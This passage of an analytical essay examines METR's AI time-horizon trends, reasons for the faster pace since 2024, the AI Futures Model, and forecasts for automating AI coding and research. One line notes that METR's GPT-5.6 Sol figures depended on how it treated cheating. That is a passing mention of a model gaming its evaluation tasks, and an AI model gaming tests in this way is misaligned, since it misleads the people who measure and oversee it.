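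The defence fails if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose METR is right about one-minute tasks but overestimates eight-hour tasks by a factor of two, with the error growing steadily in between. Going from one minute to eight hours takes 8.9 doublings on the chart but only 7.9 in reality. The true doubling time is then 100 days rather than 89, or 221 rather than 196. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon also shrinks, to 2.8 hours. Together, these corrections delay the one-month horizon by five months at the fastest pace and by almost eleven at the slowest, about 80% more than correcting the starting level alone.

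METR can't easily exclude an error of this kind, because it has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more. It's also unclear which direction the error would go. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which can't be tested with the public data. In that case, the long tasks would take a typical person longer than METR assumes, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. Noise in the time estimates has the opposite effect, since the estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high. A planner should allow for more error in the doubling time than the 10% in this reanalysis.

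### Explanations for the faster pace

Whether the pace since 2024 will last depends on what caused it.

One likely cause is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to correct results. A developer can increase this training tenfold at little cost while it takes up a small part of the computing budget, but once it takes up a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026), a forum post about METR's January figures, predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months in 2027. The earlier gains would remain after the slowdown, and two years of doubling every three and a half months makes horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months would.

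A slowdown of this kind would barely affect plans that depend on when horizons reach one month, but it would substantially change plans that depend on when they reach one working year. If horizons doubled every 89 days until the end of 2026 and every 196 days after that, they would reach one month in March 2027, only weeks later than without the slowdown, and one working year in early 2029 rather than December 2027.

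Growth showed little sign of slowing in the first months of 2026. In February, a commenter on the forum post saw a slowdown in the 80% horizons, whose growth seemed to have returned to its old slope after o3. But METR's correction in March raised most 80% horizons, and Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, compared with about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. For 50% horizons, the slowest line was at about eight and a half hours in April and the fastest at about 15 hours. METR's rough figure for Claude Mythos Preview was above both.

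If reinforcement learning is the main cause, progress should also be faster where a computer can check the answer. The November 2026 results seem to fit this prediction. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But this only shows that models are weaker at work a computer can't check. To show that they are improving more slowly at it, METR would have to repeat the tests on later models.

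Spending is another possible explanation. The computing power used for training used to grow three- to fourfold a year, and so did time horizons. Since 2024, time horizons have grown faster than training compute, so a bigger training budget can't be the whole explanation. Toby Ord has argued that much of the recent gain comes from letting models compute for longer while they work on a task, which raises the cost of each use. Developers can't keep multiplying that cost either, so his account also implies a return to the older pace. If total spending drives progress, the limit comes later. According to an estimate in the forum post, further growth at the current rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030.

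AI may also be speeding up its own development now. METR's study of Anthropic found that, on the company's internal index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of it from the public version.

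The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano disagree at least in part. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The two findings are compatible, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

AI assistance is a weak explanation for the change of pace in 2024, because its contribution at Anthropic grew over time, according to METR, and the models of early 2024 could complete only tasks of a few minutes. But it is the only one of these explanations that predicts even shorter doubling times in the years ahead. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that results from the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise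 unchanged. Only the unreleased models point to a lasting acceleration. The difference matters for a forecast because a single jump brings every later date forward by the same number of months, whereas a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

Finally, the faster pace might come partly from the choice of tasks. METR tests mostly programming, which AI developers work especially hard to improve, and revising its task suite made recent progress look faster. However, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons differed widely. If task selection is responsible, the doubling time should change again with the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. A measure based on many other tests should also show less of a speed-up.

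### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a measure. It assumes that a model m scores

σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark, where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Since many models take overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, and then convert the abilities to a convenient scale.

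The best ECI scores also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, so the faster pace is probably not just a quirk of METR's tasks.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, a horizon that doubles every 196 days corresponds to a gain of about nine ECI points a year, and one that doubles every 89 days to about 21. Forecasters use the rule to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't tested. But the rule is based on models with 80% horizons of up to about four hours, so applying it to stronger models is an extrapolation.

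The agreement between the measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Like METR's tasks, benchmark questions tend to be slightly too hard for current models and to have answers that a computer can check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. If such tests became more common after 2024, both measures could show progress speeding up at the same time, even if it did not speed up in other kinds of work.

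### Whether ability itself grows exponentially

METR's chart shows the horizon growing exponentially, while Epoch AI's shows the score rising along a fairly straight line. Both can be true because, under the rule of five points per doubling, the index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon.

This supports a more general objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but the next ten points on a test may be much easier or harder to gain than the last ten. The ECI's formula has the same problem. It treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 73% to 88% only because of the S-shaped function it uses. Another function could fit the scores about as well and make these two rises unequal.

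Measuring ability in hours leads to odd conclusions. By METR's headline figures, the horizon rose by 5.3 hours in all the years up to Claude Opus 4.5, then by about 6.7 hours between that model and Claude Opus 4.6. Hardly anyone would say that AI improved more in those ten weeks than in its entire previous history. Measuring ability in doublings sounds more reasonable, but the data don't prove that each doubling represents the same gain.

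Very long tasks raise the same doubt. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) notes that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a team can often split up a month-long software project. Many projects that take months may consist of tasks that take a few weeks. An AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might then manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and the step from 80 to 160 hours would be easier than the step from one hour to two. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

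The objection is valid for claims that ability grows exponentially, or that it grew twice as much in one year as in another, because stretching or squeezing parts of the scale can turn a straight trend into a curved one, or the reverse. It also applies to the claim that a company made two years of progress in one, which assumes that points in different parts of an index represent equal gains.

It matters much less for a dated forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model will complete half of all month-long software tasks by September 2027. Whether that turns out to be true doesn't depend on the units used for ability. Comparisons over the same range also hold. If one developer's models took two years to go from a one-hour to a ten-hour horizon and a competitor's took one year, the competitor was faster on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

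Time horizons have followed a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale for several years, which is useful evidence about the next year or two. But no law requires ability to grow that way, and the further a forecast goes beyond the tested task lengths, the less the past fit supports it.

### How forecasts of the horizon fared

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She started from the long-run trend, which gave a little less than 20 hours, and added a few hours because recent progress might be faster.

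Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. By then, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, but she noted that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler, a precisely specified job that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it.

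Cotra's January and March forecasts differ mainly in the growth rates they imply. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, METR's three lines reach 22, 45 and 124 hours at the end of 2026. Cotra's January median implies a doubling every 185 days, close to the slowest line, and her March guess implies one every 95 days or less, close to the fastest. In January she gave only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours, a figure that required a doubling every 138 days. Two weeks after she published that forecast, METR's table put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, faster than the 40-hour figure required.

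By late November 2026, Cotra's January median looked too low, though the evidence was indirect. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol fell either below her January range or above it, depending on how METR treated cheating. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based this on Anthropic's internal index, not on tests of tasks that long. His estimate presumably refers to a success rate near 50%, because Naam's own comparisons imply 80% horizons of only six to nine hours.

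For that month, METR's three lines give horizons of about 19, 36 and 90 hours. Todd's estimate therefore matches a doubling every 131 days. At that rate, horizons would reach one working month in September 2027. The estimate is above Cotra's January median and well below her March guess. If horizons had kept doubling every 89 days, the best models would already be more than halfway to one working month and would reach it in February 2027.

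## Turning a growth rate into a forecast date

Extending METR's trend gives the date when AI reaches a certain time horizon. Planners usually want the date of an event, such as the moment an AI company stops needing human programmers. To get from one to the other, a forecaster has to answer three questions that METR's tests don't settle: what horizon the event requires, whether horizons will keep growing at the same rate, and how much AI will speed up its own development.

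The AI Futures Project makes its answers explicit in the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation it published in December 2025 and has since revised. In the post that introduced it, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group admits that only some of the inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### The inputs of the AI Futures Model

The simulation's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The technical definition requires the AI, working without human coders and using at most 5% of the company's computing power, to keep the company's work moving as fast as human coders would without AI.

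The forecaster starts with METR's 80% horizons and an estimate of how fast they are doubling now, then chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Until April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years of human work.

The simulation then translates horizons into effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half as much computation for the same result. Unlike a line fitted to release dates, a forecast based on effective compute can account for a slowdown. Growth in chip production, investment, energy and the supply of researchers may slow, and horizons would then grow more slowly too.

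Another input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. The last part of the calculation is feedback. As AI takes over more of the coding, the company can run experiments sooner, which improves its software faster and so raises effective compute.

Forecasters enter a range for each uncertain input. A simulation repeatedly draws one value from each range and calculates a date, and these dates form a probability distribution. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025, the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the simulation and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo's inputs gave 2029, and he added a year.

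After the Automated Coder, the simulation tracks research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. An AI whose research taste matches the best human researcher's is a Superhuman AI Researcher. How soon this follows depends on how good the AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

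### A worked example

The following figures come from simple arithmetic, not from the AI Futures Model. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, which was about 70 minutes in February 2026.

One working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 1,714 times the starting horizon, or 10.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon reaches that length after 43 months, in September 2029. Requiring three working years instead adds 1.6 doublings and moves the date to March 2030, 49 months after the start.

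Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4 months, the second 3.6, the third 3.24, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

T = d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

where d is the length of the first doubling and r the ratio of each doubling to the previous one. With d = 4 and r = 0.9, a horizon of one working year takes only 27 months and one of three years takes 29.

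As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed d/(1 − r), which here is 40 months. The horizon would be infinite by June 2029, three months before the steady four-month pace would reach one working year.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to one working year | Months to three working years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 90 | never |
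| The same | 43 | 49 | never |
| 5% shorter | 34 | 37 | 80 |
| 10% shorter | 27 | 29 | 40 |
| 15% shorter | 22 | 23 | 27 |

The required horizon matters less when growth speeds up. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether an Automated Coder would require an 80% horizon of one month or one of a hundred years. If the doubling time stays constant, those two requirements are 41 months apart. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they are only about a year apart, because the later doublings are so short. A forecaster who expects such growth can be vague about the requirement, but the forecast date then depends nearly entirely on the ratio r.

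### The argument for superexponential growth

The AI Futures Project argues for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If AI systems eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, their time horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become superexponential at some point.

This argument has a weakness. METR's measure depends on an AI model's success rate, so an 80% horizon is infinite only if the model succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length. People may not reach that rate, since METR's professionals failed in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. An AI could therefore outperform people on tasks of every length and still have a finite horizon. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the question is confusing and depends on how one interprets horizon lengths, and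 its website lets users choose exponential growth instead.

The argument for an infinite horizon implies only that the curve bends eventually, and there is very little evidence about whether that happens in 2026 or 2040. In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa called the argument a good one, but he pointed out that the input governing superexponential growth could by itself move the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. A planner can't do much with a 22-year range, and running the simulation more times won't narrow it.

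Kokotajlo's forecast is also sensitive to the assumed growth curve. With his other inputs unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delayed the forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with a doubling every four months, roughly the recent pace, gave 2030. He preferred superexponential growth on theoretical grounds, but he didn't think the faster pace since 2024 was evidence for it, because other benchmarks had also sped up and nobody expected superexponential growth on those. He thought a temporary boost from reinforcement learning was a more likely cause.

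More measurements would be slow to show whether doubling times are steady or shrinking. In the worked example, after one year the horizon is 9.3 hours with steady doublings and 12.2 hours if each doubling is 10% shorter. METR's error bars are far too wide to separate those two figures. After two years the horizons are 75 and 484 hours, which are easy to tell apart, but by then the faster curve is only three months from a horizon of one working year. Testers would also need tasks that take people weeks or months. Kokotajlo worried in December that METR would have given up measuring horizons by 2027 because of the cost of such tasks, and that forecasters might then be unable to tell which curve progress was following.

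The group's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. METR's trend goes back to 2019, so at the start of 2026 the rule would have supported extending it to about 2033. The faster pace dates only from 2024, so the rule would have supported extending it only to about 2028. Even the shorter of the two steady-pace forecasts in the worked example assumes the faster pace will last until September 2029.

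### How much AI speeds up its own development

Modeling the feedback from AI-assisted research has already caused one large forecasting error. Using Lifland's median inputs, the simulation that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 put a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model put the same milestone in December 2031, almost five years later.

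About two of those years came from giving AI assistance a smaller effect before coding is fully automated. In the old simulation, if AI doubled the speed of research, software went on improving twice as fast indefinitely. In practice, each improvement takes more work once the easy ones run out. A bug in the old simulation also exaggerated how much AI systems would help along the way. Another two years came from expecting slower growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old version left out. The remaining year came from updated estimates, mostly about time horizons.

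The group says that these improvements to the simulation changed its views more than the new evidence from 2025 did. The date moved by years mainly because the group found mistakes in its own reasoning, and error bars on a time horizon don't account for such mistakes.

In February 2026, Kwa published a deliberately simpler alternative, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons at all. Kwa thought the time horizon too poorly defined to determine whether its growth is superexponential. Software efficiency S improves at the rate

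S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β),

where L is the amount of human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half the work, human effort goes twice as far, and if it does 99%, human effort goes a hundred times as far. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, so it approaches 100% but never gets there.

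The exponent α keeps the feedback modest. Once AI has taken over 99% of the tasks, effective labour is a hundred times greater. At α = 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, that increase would speed up research by a factor of only about 2.5 if computing power stayed the same, because the shortage of computing power would hold back most of the gain.

Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research was still in 2032, even though his calculation rules out both superexponential growth and complete automation. A date in the early 2030s therefore doesn't depend on either. Setting β to 0.9, which makes improvements much harder to find, delayed the median only to 2034. He concluded that any reasonable calculation of this kind would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it.

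That conclusion is stronger than the inputs justify. Kwa calls them educated guesses, taken partly from other forecasts and partly from asking around, and says he spent about 15 hours in total. He also thinks the calculation probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025. Leaving out the time horizon removes one poorly known quantity, but the forecaster must now guess how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automated work. That input was one of the two that changed Kwa's date the most.

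### The forecast revision of April 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved the other way in 2026, this time mainly because of new measurements. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

1. They switched to METR's new task suite, TH1.1.
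2. They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland).
4. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The new models' results are plainly new data. The new suite mostly measured old models again, with more long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. The new doubling times draw on the first two reasons, so the three are not separate pieces of evidence. They also involve judgment, because somebody had to decide how far back to look. A doubling time of four months is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023 and noticeably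 longer than its figure since 2024. The lower requirement is purely a judgment, since no test had shown that an AI with a one-year horizon could replace a company's programmers.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. With steady doublings, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months brings the date for a three-year horizon forward by about 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year brings it forward another 6 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the figures are 11 and 2 months. The doubling time therefore accounts for at least three-quarters of the change in both cases. Lifland's forecast also suggests that the doubling time mattered more, since his date moved by about a year and a half without any announced change in his requirement.

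In December, Kokotajlo had written that he would shorten his forecast if benchmark trends kept up their pace, and that he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The trend kept up its pace, and he shortened the forecast. Few forecasters say beforehand what would change their minds, so this is an unusually clear case of measurements changing a forecast. It is not perfectly clear, because he had also written in December that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next revision to go in that direction. The April post also mentions the rapid growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

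### Coding uplift and revenue as alternatives

By August 2026, the group no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagree about superexponential growth. They added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

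The first method extends the trend in uplift among programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and assume it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and counting from August 2026 gives a forecast of May 2028.

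The advantage is that the end point matters less. The full simulation implies an uplift of about 32 at the Automated Coder, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. But the starting point is much less certain than with time horizons. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder in May 2029, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027.

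The growth rate of uplift is also poorly known. In Anthropic's surveys, staff estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview had arrived ahead of the company's long-term trend. They reasoned that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration was growing. It might well have been, since excitement about AI coding rose a lot over the same months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to other researchers.

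In December, Kokotajlo said that a series of good uplift studies, one every six months for several years, would be a much better trend to extend than METR's time-horizon trend. No such series existed then, and the August forecast does not use one. Uplift relates more directly to the milestone, but for now the time horizon is much better measured.

The revenue method uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what the leading developer would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. They tie revenue to the index rather than to the calendar so that a slowdown in building data centres, or a speed-up from AI-assisted research, also changes the revenue forecast. The method the group described in December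 was cruder. It extended the industry's revenue of about $20 billion at 4.1-fold growth a year until it reached $100 trillion, around the end of 2031.

Revenue is hard to fake, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, neither of which reflects the ability of its AI. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. The forecasters expected that growth to slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year, which is another judgment that makes the forecast date later.

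With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves only a little weight, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they share a simulation of computing power, staff and feedback. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have been biased without noticing. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift inputs.

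The final forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026 looked like this:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people use the same simulation and have seen much the same evidence, yet their medians span more than two years and their 90% dates span forty years. Much of the difference comes from how far they trust the simulation. Kokotajlo adopted its result almost unchanged, moving the date forward by a month. Halstead thought the simulation's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. The foundation in the earlier example, choosing between a one-year and a five-year project, would make opposite choices under Kokotajlo's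 and Lifland's forecasts.

The August post also clarifies that the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. Before that, the group had not thought much about the question, and some members had assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied. Anyone who expects regulation or voluntary pauses would need to add that delay separately. The group moved its dates forward again in November 2026, and the AI commentator Zvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he thought the shift was too large.

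### Grading the predictions of *AI 2027*

Forecasters can also write a detailed scenario and later compare its pace with that of actual events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a note raising the figure to about 75%.

In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, full automation would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and arrive in the summer of 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the date for the 65% pace to mid-2028.

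The individual results behind the average differ widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for leading AI companies. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

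The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's 2025 simulation, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the group's published curve, which contained an error. The overall grade also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August the group was quoting a range of 70 to 90%, but it had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, so faster progress doesn't fully explain the rise from 65%.

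Uplift, the measure closest to the Automated Coder, was well behind schedule. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate had been too high because it wrote the scenario before METR published a study that found AI slowed programmers down. By late 2025, its estimate of uplift was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. The group suggested that the grade was therefore arguably too harsh. That may be right, but overestimating how much AI already helps makes a forecast of automated research too early.

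Accurate predictions for 2025 are also weak evidence that the predictions for 2027 are right. *AI 2027* is famous for its predictions about what happens after coding is automated and AI research accelerates dramatically. Its 2025 predictions cover benchmark scores, revenue and data centres before AI does much to speed up AI research. Someone who expected ordinary growth throughout could have made similar predictions for 2025 and disagreed completely about later years.

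### Forecasters who give the trends less weight

Surveys of experts have produced much later dates than trend forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date for AI that can do everything people can was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The definitions are meant to describe roughly similar levels of ability, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't worked out a consistent view. The survey also predates METR's chart and the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so its later dates aren't a considered rejection of trend forecasts.

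In January 2026, Malcolm Murray, a risk-management expert who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had moved their dates back because AI performance is so uneven. He added that the enormous inertia of the real world would delay any complete transformation of society. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report based on an article in The Guardian, quotes these remarks.

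Unevenness matters directly for the Automated Coder milestone, because a company can't dismiss its engineers while the AI still fails at a few essential tasks. Inertia matters less there, because an AI company can change its own programming practices in weeks. It matters more for plans about employment or the wider economy, where a date for the Automated Coder is at best a starting point.

Naam objects to the measurements themselves. He argues that horizons on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than those on METR's tests, and that at OpenAI they grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend imply. If real horizons were always a tenth of the measured ones, the steady-pace dates in the worked example would be only 13 months later. But if real horizons took eight months to double instead of four, the example's 43 months would become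 86, even with the same starting point, and a horizon of one working year would arrive in 2033.

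## How far benchmark results carry over to real research work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that AI agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. Benchmark scores suggest a task length of almost nine hours at the same success rate.

Forecasts such as the arrival date of the Automated Coder concern work inside an AI company, but they rely on time horizons measured on self-contained tasks that a program can grade. If success on these tasks carries over only partly to real work, the forecast dates are too early. The size of the error depends on whether horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor or also grow more slowly.

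### How test tasks differ from a researcher's work

A METR task comes with everything a person needs to solve it. A researcher at an AI company also relies on unwritten knowledge, such as why a colleague gave up on an approach last spring. The professionals who provided the human times for METR's tasks lacked that kind of background, as the models did, but in real work an agent competes with insiders who have it. METR's maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than its outside contractors, which gives an idea of how much background helps.

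Tests also need a goal precise enough for a program to check. Witkin quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. By contrast, if a manager asks why a new model writes worse summaries, the researcher has to decide what "worse" means and when to stop looking. Lee similarly writes in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that people on real projects can disagree about whether the work succeeded.

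None of the tasks in METR's original paper involved other agents, and METR expected that coordinating or competing with others would make tasks harder. Few required careful use of a scarce resource, whereas at an AI company, a badly planned experiment can use up computing power that another team was waiting for.

Feedback is also slower in real research. On a test, the agent can usually run its program, see that it fails and try again within minutes, but it takes longer to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Developers also struggle to train models for such work, since reinforcement learning needs a result to reward.

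The last difference is how reliable the work has to be. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that a graph of 50% success cannot show reliable performance. He added that METR's existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement if the required success rate was 80% or 95%.

Users can work with a less reliable agent if they can easily spot its failures. Take a six-hour task that an agent completes 35% of the time. If checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task themselves whenever the agent fails, the expected time is 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours, so delegating saves time even though the agent usually fails. The saving disappears once checking takes 2.1 hours, and a mistake that slips through can waste far more time than the task itself takes. TechRadar's *OpenAI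 claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that apparently finished assignments at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR (2026) applied its method outside software and reported in January that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent has to work from what appears on a screen. One reason was that models perceive images poorly. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or roughly two years of progress at four months per doubling.

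The time horizon was shorter still for a physical task, at about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 making coffee. Horizons differ so much between tasks that it is misleading to give a model's time horizon without naming the kind of work.

The time-horizon method may not work at all for some sets of tasks, because a horizon has no clear meaning if task length doesn't predict success. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, so success should have fallen as prices rose. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why it hadn't.

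### Tests of judgment and open-ended research

In METR's judgment tasks of November 2026, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but the result for designing AI evaluations is less clear. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar marks an acceptable attempt and a useful design has to be better than that.

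On either reading, models improved at designing evaluations within a year, so progress isn't limited to work that a computer can grade. But two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and the full title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues ends with "getting harder to measure".

Research taste has also proved hard to test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is meant to measure it in AI safety research. According to Zvi, newer models score lower than older ones once a shortcut is removed, and some score below chance. Guessing would not produce scores that low, so these models' answers must differ systematically from the answer key. Zvi suggests that the key may partly reflect one philosophy of research. The AI Futures Model uses research taste to get from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman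 AI Researcher, so its forecast of the later milestone is based on even less measurement than its forecast of the first.

METR got a more usable number by testing AI models on research that is open-ended but easy to score. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs.

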